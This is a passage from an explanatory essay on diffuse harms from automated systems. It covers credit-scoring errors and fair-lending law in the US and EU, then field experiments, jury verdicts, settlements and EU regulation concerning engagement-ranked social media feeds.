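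In American federal courts, by contrast, the party offering a computer's output must show that it is what that party claims, for example with evidence that the process gives accurate results. Since 2017 a written certificate has often been enough. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment, over the Justice Department's objection. The rule would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output probably rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. On the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

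The American proposal would have courts examine reliability in the individual case, a step the English presumption lets a prosecutor skip. But its drafters had machine learning in mind, and it might well not cover Horizon, because adding up a branch's takings is bookkeeping that needs no expert.

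## Whom does credit scoring harm, and how would anyone know?

A person refused a loan usually can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake, because the score behind it predicts whether she would have repaid money she never received. A sub-postmaster accused over a false shortfall, by contrast, at least knew that she had not taken the money.

A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to repay a debt. Lenders rely on scores most, but landlords, insurers and employers use them too, according to Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021).

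### How a score is built and used

Credit bureaus collect reports from lenders about who has borrowed money and who has paid late. To build a score, modellers take the files of many past borrowers and mark those who later fell seriously behind, usually by 90 days or more. They then fit a statistical model that predicts this outcome from the rest of the file. The five factors that matter most are how many accounts a person has had, how long her credit history is, whether she has defaulted before, how much of her available credit she uses, and how many types of loan she has held. American law forbids the use of race, and the scores also leave out income.

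The model estimates the odds that a person will repay, and a formula converts the logarithm of those odds into points. Suppose that at 600 points ten people repay for every one who defaults, and that each extra 20 points doubles the odds. At 620 points, 20 people repay for every defaulter, and at 640 points, 40 do. A lender that can afford at most one default in every 21 loans would refuse anyone below 620.

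A score can harm people through the variables it uses, through gaps in its data and through the number of lenders that share it.

### Variables that stand in for group membership

A model that leaves out race can still treat racial groups differently if it uses another variable closely related to race, such as postcode. Lawyers call the result disparate impact, meaning that a rule that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than others.

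A common first check is to compare approval rates. If a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the ratio is 0.75. That is below the 0.8 that American employment regulators have used as a rule of thumb since 1978, though the rule is not a legal standard for lending. The ratio also doesn't explain the gap. The second group may default more often, perhaps because its members earn less, or the score may be inaccurate for them.

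Blattner and Nelson cite 2012 research which found that the variables in typical credit scoring models do not act as proxies for race and ethnicity. In their own tests, machine-learning models were better than a simpler model at predicting from a credit file whether someone belonged to a minority, so the risk of such proxies may grow as lenders adopt more complex methods.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models, then used a simple model of a credit market to work out which loans lenders would offer with each. Machine learning can widen gaps between groups by reconstructing an excluded characteristic from permitted variables, or by capturing more complicated relationships between those variables and default. They attributed the changes they found mainly to the second mechanism.

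Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new models, and differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups. The researchers reported in a VoxEU column, however, that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a mortgage at all. A lender that switched to machine learning might therefore approve more Black applicants but charge them more on average. These are predictions from a model of the market, and real lenders may set prices differently.

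### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

A thin credit file has few accounts or covers few years. Someone who has always paid cash, or who has just moved to the country, may be a safe borrower with almost nothing on record to show it.

In an invented example, 1,000 creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for loans. In both groups, a lender using the score wrongly refuses 45 per cent of those with thin credit files and 5 per cent of those with fuller ones.

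| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with thin files | 125 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused, thin file | about 56 | 225 |
| Wrongly refused, fuller file | about 44 | 25 |
| All wrongly refused | 100 | 250 |

The error rate is 10 per cent for group A and 25 per cent for group B, although the model contains no group variable and gives identical files the same score.

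Blattner and Nelson looked for this effect in the credit records of 50 million Americans, which they combined with property and marketing data. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a minority. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether those people fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the next two years.

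Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random scores would get 0.5 and perfect scores would get 1. Accuracy was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

To find out why, they built their own models from the records of about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight barely changed the gap. The contents of applicants' credit files mattered much more. The commercial score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

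Differences in the make-up of credit files explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest concerned people with no past defaults, for whom the score has to predict a first one. Adding data on payday loans didn't help, and the researchers suspected that minority and low-income borrowers face more unpredictable income shocks.

They also estimated how much this affects approvals. Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants, compared with more than half of other applicants. In a simulation that made scores as precise for minority applicants as for others, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that rise came from approving people whom a lender with perfect knowledge of their risk would have accepted. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also exposed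 some who were bad risks. The paper's headline claim that better scores would halve the disparities is therefore too broad.

A wrongful refusal can also cause later ones, and the harm can build up over years. Someone refused a loan can't build a record of repaying it, so her file stays thin and her next score is no more accurate. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis (hysteresis means that an effect persists after its cause has gone).

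### One score, many lenders

A refused applicant can normally try another bank. That helps much less if the second bank uses the same score.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. Researchers use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get the same bad result wherever they go.

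Each lender has an error rate of 10 per cent in both markets, so an audit of any one lender would give the same result in either. To see the difference, someone would have to follow the same applicants from lender to lender. The harm arises only because many firms share one component.

Real markets fall between these extremes. American lenders buy files from different bureaus, choose different cut-offs and consider other information, such as an applicant's income and existing debts. When Blattner and Nelson removed that other information from their simulation and left only the credit score, the gap between groups in wrongful refusals grew. But an error may spread beyond lending if a landlord or employer checks the same file.

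### Were loan officers any fairer?

Before lenders relied on scores, loan decisions were often made by staff, who had prejudices. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) looked at a British lender that charged high interest rates and assigned applications to loan examiners more or less at random. Some examiners were stricter than others, so the researchers could study applicants who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one.

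If examiners were unbiased, these borderline applicants should have been about equally profitable whatever their background. But borderline immigrant and older applicants earned the firm more in the long run, so examiners had held them to a higher standard. The bias disappeared when the researchers used the short-run measure by which the firm judged its examiners. The firm had used a measure that rewards quick results as a proxy for long-run profit, and people rather than software chose the loans.

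American mortgages allow a comparison with automated lending. Two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many of these loans against default for a fee that depends largely on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The risk of default therefore gives lenders little reason to charge different rates to borrowers who match on both, so researchers can look for discrimination in any difference that remains.

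*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more in mortgage interest than other borrowers of equal risk. On loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, online (fintech) lenders had interest-rate gaps similar to those of other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which often go to people with small deposits, fintech lenders had smaller gaps for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

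The case for automation was stronger for approvals. An earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. It found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals, and suggested that competition from algorithmic lenders, or easier comparison shopping, might have helped reduce discrimination generally.

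Automation seems to have reduced unfair refusals but left much of the unfair pricing in place. The 2019 version estimated that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more for a first mortgage, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. No borrower would notice that on a monthly statement, and it can be detected only by comparing thousands of loans.

### When a fairness rule does harm later

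One response to unequal approval rates is to require lenders to approve each group at the same rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how such a rule affects the group it is meant to protect. In their model, a borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults, so a loan can leave her worse off.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that repaying a loan adds 50 points to her score and defaulting takes away 100. The bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default.

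| Chance of repaying | Average change in score | Average result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | +35 points | $50 profit |
| 75 per cent | +12.5 points | $25 loss |
| 60 per cent | −10 points | $100 loss |

A bank that only wants profit lends to people whose loans it expects to be profitable. It passes over others who would have gained from a loan on average. A rule that makes the bank approve more people from a disadvantaged group helps if the extra loans go to people who would gain on average, and does harm if they go to people who would end up worse off on average.

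Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates across groups can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average credit score. So can a second rule, which requires equal approval rates only among the people in each group who would repay. The second rule can also lead a bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. A profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that it is more selective than borrowers' own interests require. If the bank underestimates how well a group repays, both rules become more likely to help that group. The researchers tested the rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, and the results agreed with the theory.

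The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as having no effect on a person's score, so the slow damage that Blattner and Nelson describe appears only as a growing gap between groups. It also assumes the bank knows how a loan will affect each borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that learns these effects from records of what followed past decisions, so a lender could use it only for effects that have been measured.

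### What a refused applicant can see

American lenders must send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. It must state the main reasons for the refusal or explain how to ask for them. If a credit report played a part, the notice must also name the bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant she can get a free copy.

This works well when the reason given is an unpaid debt she never had, because she can dispute it. If she has a thin file, the reason given may be, correctly, that her credit history is too short. But she won't learn from the notice that scores are less accurate for people like her, how many of them would have repaid, or whether the next five lenders will use the same score.

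She also has no way to prove that the score was wrong. A Robodebt recipient could look for old payslips, but a refused borrower has no record of repayments she never had the chance to make. The lender discovers a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. This is diffuse harm in the strict sense, since even she and the lender may be unable to identify a wrongful refusal.

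Applicants would learn little by comparing their results with those of a few others. If a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, 20 applicants from each would get about 12 approvals and 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only a large set of records can show the pattern, and often nobody has one that includes race. Mortgage lenders have to record it, but Regulation B, the main American rule on discrimination in lending, restricts its collection for most other consumer credit. The restriction is meant to keep race out of decisions, but it also makes unequal results harder to find.

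### American law after the 2026 rule

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. For decades the regulation included an "effects test", which let borrowers challenge a neutral rule because of its results, without showing that anyone intended to discriminate. The lender could defend the rule as a business necessity, and the challenger could respond that another method would serve the business equally well with less harm.

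In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules of this kind, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the bureau had taken the position that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

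Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that the new rule has an exception for neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A scoring model fitted to past repayments would rarely meet that condition. The thin-file error can occur without any such intention, so a lender could know that its score wrongly refuses 25 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another and still face no claim under this regulation.

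The CFPB argues that the Act never mentions disparate impact and lacks the wording that has supported such claims under other laws. Its opponents reply that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court has read the same phrase in employment law to cover effects. Two non-profits and two companies sued in May 2026. The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sell lenders statistical analysis or software for finding bias, so they also have a commercial interest in the case.

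They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, which also reports that no suspension was sought. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

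Mortgage applicants may still be able to bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. Applicants for car loans and credit cards can't use that Act.

The CFPB also reduced the data available to anyone looking for discrimination against small businesses. Under a May 2026 rule, lenders no longer have to report the prices they charge these borrowers or their reasons for refusing them, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders don't have to comply with the remaining requirements until January 2028, according to the bureau's notice of the rule.

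### A right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It also entitles them to meaningful information about how such decisions work.

A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had reached her score. The company explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that EU rules on automated decisions did not apply to it, because it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

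The court worried that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in responsibility. The bank would have to answer for a decision based on a score it couldn't explain, and the bureau, which could explain the score, would not have to answer for anything. Reed and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI products that pass through several firms, though here it arose with a single score and two firms.

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the bureau had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would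 reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

These rulings give a person a better explanation of a single decision. She might learn that two more years of credit history would have changed the decision, but not that people in her group are wrongly refused more than twice as often as others.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing harm to groups. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. Even then, they may not cover every score, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of long-established methods, such as logistic regression, from the Act's definition of AI. Blattner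 and Nelson found about the same accuracy gap between groups with logistic regression as with machine learning.

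## What do experiments show about the harms of engagement-ranked feeds?

Someone who has spent ten years on social media can't find out how she would have felt or voted without it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with other people in the study. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. Social media might do harm even if nobody ranked the posts. Engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply or keep watching, might add harm of its own. Widespread use of ranked feeds might also change a country in ways that no experiment on single users would reveal.

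### Life with and without social media

Some of the best evidence on mental health comes from Facebook's early years, when the company opened the site to one group of American colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used student health surveys to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after the site arrived, a small shift for an average student. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

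Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, when almost every college already had the site. Until then, students mostly looked at one another's profile pages, so a ranking algorithm can explain little of this effect.

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media for a while. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe two such experiments in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 2020 team, led by Hunt Allcott, later reported that users who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than users who left for only one week. For Instagram,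 the gain was 0.04 standard deviations.

These gains are real but small. The participants were adult volunteers, whereas most lawsuits about social media concern people who started using it as children.

### Replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of feed ranking took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The study lasted three months and had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

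Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Despite these changes, the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One reduced the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced the posts that users had reshared. Neither made people's opinions less polarised, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, interviewed Guess about the three studies and concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization", in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

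Critics objected that Meta changed its ranked feed during the study. Around the election, the company introduced dozens of emergency "break glass" measures to limit misinformation and inflammatory posts. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these measures had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter.

Random assignment still made the study a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn. But the study can't show whether Facebook's normal ranking, without the emergency measures, would have had as little effect. The criticism applies most to the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, because the ranked feed contained unusually little of it at the time.

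### Switching ranking on at X

Most participants in the 2020 study had used a ranked feed for years before the study switched it off. If the feed had already changed their opinions or the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching users in both directions on X, which lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed.

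The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. About three-quarters were using the ranked feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

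Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party, which party they identified with, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

The accounts people followed may explain why switching to the ranked feed had an effect but switching away from it did not. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the ranking off would still see posts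 from those accounts.

People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differ from those who accepted the default, so they may also respond differently to ranking, and random assignment can't remove that difference. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences and got much the same result, but they accept that unmeasured traits could contribute. The effect also came mostly from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform, under one owner, in one summer.

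It is also debatable whether a shift towards conservative opinions is a harm. People change their minds for good reasons too, and an equal shift to the left would raise the same question. The stronger objection is that a company's ranking formula changed people's political opinions without their knowledge, and they would probably have said the new opinions were their own.

According to the code X published in 2023, its ranker scored posts largely by the predicted chance of actions such as likes and replies. This makes it closer to the click predictor, rated medium to low on agency earlier, than to a recommender that plans for long-term use. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of ranker, so they give no direct evidence on whether more agency makes the harm worse.

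### Ranking by what users say they want

Engagement is a proxy for what people value, and the two can differ. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they asked about 800 users to judge posts from their own ranked feeds and posts they would have seen in chronological order.

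The ranked feed contained more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ordered by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, although it may have shown people more posts from their own side. The study measured reactions to single posts, so it can't show whether months of such posts change anyone's opinions.

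Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). Their browser extension reordered people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or opposition to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. The 1,256 participants used the altered feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign.

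People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared the change to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. That comparison describes only the size of the effect, since ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' default ranking in another large field experiment. Four of the five were meant to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. Only three of the measured outcomes showed significant effects: polarisation, how positively users experienced the platform, and time spent on it. Mental health and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. The paper concludes that a feed can reduce polarisation without sacrificing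 engagement.

A company might therefore reduce polarisation at little cost to its business, though these experiments don't show that its existing ranking caused the polarisation. Reducing hostility in a feed can help even when the hostility came from elsewhere.

### Why small effects are so hard to detect

A harm can be too small for any user to notice and still matter. Suppose one user in ten scores badly enough on a mental health questionnaire to count as depressed, and scores follow a bell curve. If a feed makes everyone's score worse by 0.03 standard deviations, the share rises from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. Among 10 million users, about 54,000 more would count as depressed, but neither they nor their doctors could tell that the feed was the reason.

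To detect so small a change, researchers need very large groups. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the required chance of detecting a real effect. Because the formula squares the effect size, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

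| Size of effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |

In the X experiment, the two groups that started with the chronological feed contained 580 and 626 people. By this formula, comparing them could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more, or roughly 0.12 after adjusting for participants' known characteristics. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes of about that size. If the true effect were half as large, the study would probably have missed it. When studies of this size find a small effect, they tend to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates are statistically significant.

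The Meta experiments were much larger. If 23,000 people are split equally between two feeds, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04. Their null results are therefore evidence against an effect of 0.1 on attitudes over three months, but they don't rule out one of 0.02.

### Effects that spread between people

Even a very large experiment can miss most of a harm if it changes individual feeds one at a time. Suppose that ranking makes a user 0.02 standard deviations more hostile through the posts in her own feed, and another 0.06 more hostile indirectly, because her friends are angrier too and because politicians and journalists have learned to write posts that rank well. Switching off ranking for her alone removes only the first effect. The indirect effect still reaches both her and the comparison group, so the study finds an effect of 0.02, although switching off ranking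 for the whole country would have reduced hostility by 0.08.

Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. It can also make an experiment overstate benefits. If ranking gives some users more attention at the expense of others, the experiment may find a gain for the favoured users that would vanish if everyone had the same feed.

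Researchers can deal with interference by changing the feed for whole communities at once, but that takes many more people. People in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person from that town adds less information. If each town contributes 1,000 users and just 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome lies between towns, the number needed rises about elevenfold. Detecting an effect of 0.03 would then take about 190,000 people, or 190 towns, in each group. Such an experiment would almost certainly need a platform's cooperation.

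The college study avoided part of this problem because Facebook reached each campus as a whole. Its estimate includes any harm that students did to one another through the site, which may be one reason it is larger than the gains from deactivating an account.

Another limitation is that none of the experiments on feeds lasted a year, while people have used some of these platforms for well over a decade. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models how a ranking and its audience affect each other over time. Popular posts rise, more people see and react to them, and the ranking adjusts to those reactions. In two controlled experiments testing the model, combining personalisation with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. Such experiments can isolate this feedback, but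 they can't show how strong it is on a real platform, where people also have jobs, friends and other sources of news.

### Two ways to read the evidence

The sceptical reading is that ranked feeds do little, and that the harms critics describe come mainly from elsewhere. The largest experiments changed what people saw and how long they stayed, but found no effect on political attitudes. The X experiment also found no change in party loyalty or dislike of the other party. People already hold most of their opinions before they see a feed, and they choose many of the accounts that shape it.

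The opposing reading is that the experiments tested too little for too short a time. They changed the feeds of individual adults for weeks or months, after years of use, while everyone around them kept their usual feeds. The Meta study also ran while emergency measures were in force. The X results suggest that the effect of switching a ranking off understates the effect it had while it was on.

The sceptics have the better case on short-term effects on an average adult, which seem to be small where they exist. Their case is weaker on accumulated or social effects, which hardly any of these studies could have detected, though that doesn't mean such effects exist. If people treat every null result as proof that the experiment was too weak, no result could ever count against the claim of harm. Only another kind of evidence could show whether these effects exist, such as a change in ranking that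 reaches some regions or countries years before others.

Both readings can also be true, each for different people. If three users in every hundred got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.03 standard deviations. A platform could seriously harm a small minority while nearly every experiment detected no effect.

### How juries attributed the harm

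A court hearing one person's claim has to decide what happened to her, and an average over thousands of users can't settle that. In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that her account is more likely true than not. Under California law, the defendant's negligence need only have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if other causes contributed.

The first such case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. She blamed features including recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications for her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March 2026, after a seven-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages,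 according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

Meta argued that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app, as The News' *'Addictive by design'* reported. This is reasonable as a claim about research, but the jury had evidence about KGM that no survey collects, such as her history of use and her diagnoses. Her lawyers also showed the jury internal Meta documents. In one, according to The Free Press Journal, someone at the company had written that success with teenagers depended on attracting them before their teens. Documents like this show what a company wanted and help prove negligence, but they don't show what its product did to a particular girl. No experiment could have shown the jurors that they should divide the blame 70 to 30.

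A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta, finding that the company had misled the public about safety and exposed children to harm. The penalties came to $375 million (Thubron, *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students*). A jury can find that a company misled people about a risk without anyone measuring how many people the risk affected.

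### Settlements without findings

Most of the money has come from settlements, which don't determine whether social media caused the harm. A Kentucky school district with about 1,600 students sought more than $60 million to deal with the effects of social media on their mental health. Four companies paid it a total of about $27 million shortly before a trial planned for June, according to CNA's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. About 1,200 other school districts had brought similar claims.

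In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17.1 billion (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, 2026) to end a federal trial brought by a group of states. It also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (KTVQ, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). The deal came before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify (Bangor Daily News, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

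Other reports put the total at up to $18 billion, paid over ten years. According to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of that unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements with the states. Florida rejected the deal as too small and plans to go to trial.

In late October, Meta also settled with the two teenagers whose claims were about to be heard by a second Los Angeles jury. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that this left Snap as the only defendant. According to Morris, Bloomberg counted about 9,800 cases still pending against the four largest companies.

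Unlike in Robodebt or Horizon, finding someone to answer for the harm was easier than proving its cause, because users always knew which companies ran the platforms. The verdicts and payments also provide little evidence about ranking in particular, because the plaintiffs blamed a combination of features. Several of these, such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications, would work just as well with a chronological feed, and none of the feed experiments tested them separately.

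### What European regulators have to show

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, can therefore penalise a company for ignoring a serious risk without proving harm to any particular user. This approach suits diffuse harms much better than lawsuits do, but the Commission still needs evidence of the risk.

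Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, points out that the term "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She describes it as a combination of features, user data and algorithms that serves to keep people using a service for as long as possible. She attributes part of its pull to uncertainty. As with a slot machine, users don't know whether the next scroll will bring something they enjoy, so they keep going.

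In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Act. It thought these features could put users into an "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). According to *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* (TRT World), a spokesperson supported the case by saying that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on the app. Such figures don't show what the children would otherwise have done, or how much of their time on TikTok is due to its design.

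In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). On 6 November it addressed ranking itself. TikTok's "For You" feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, and the Commission thinks this can lead vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

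The Commission also found that TikTok's ranking gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. Its suggested changes included giving those requests more weight and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. The resulting feed would resemble the one Milli and colleagues simulated, which contained less hostility but may have shown people more posts from their own political side. Their study covered political posts on Twitter, so it is only a rough guide to how these changes would affect a teenager watching videos about dieting.

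None of these preliminary findings had led to a final decision by early November. TikTok called the latest ones "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If TikTok then changed its feed only in Europe, researchers could compare whole countries with and without the change, which the experiments on single users could not do.

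## Does a feed that optimises clicks fail in the same way as a misaligned agent?

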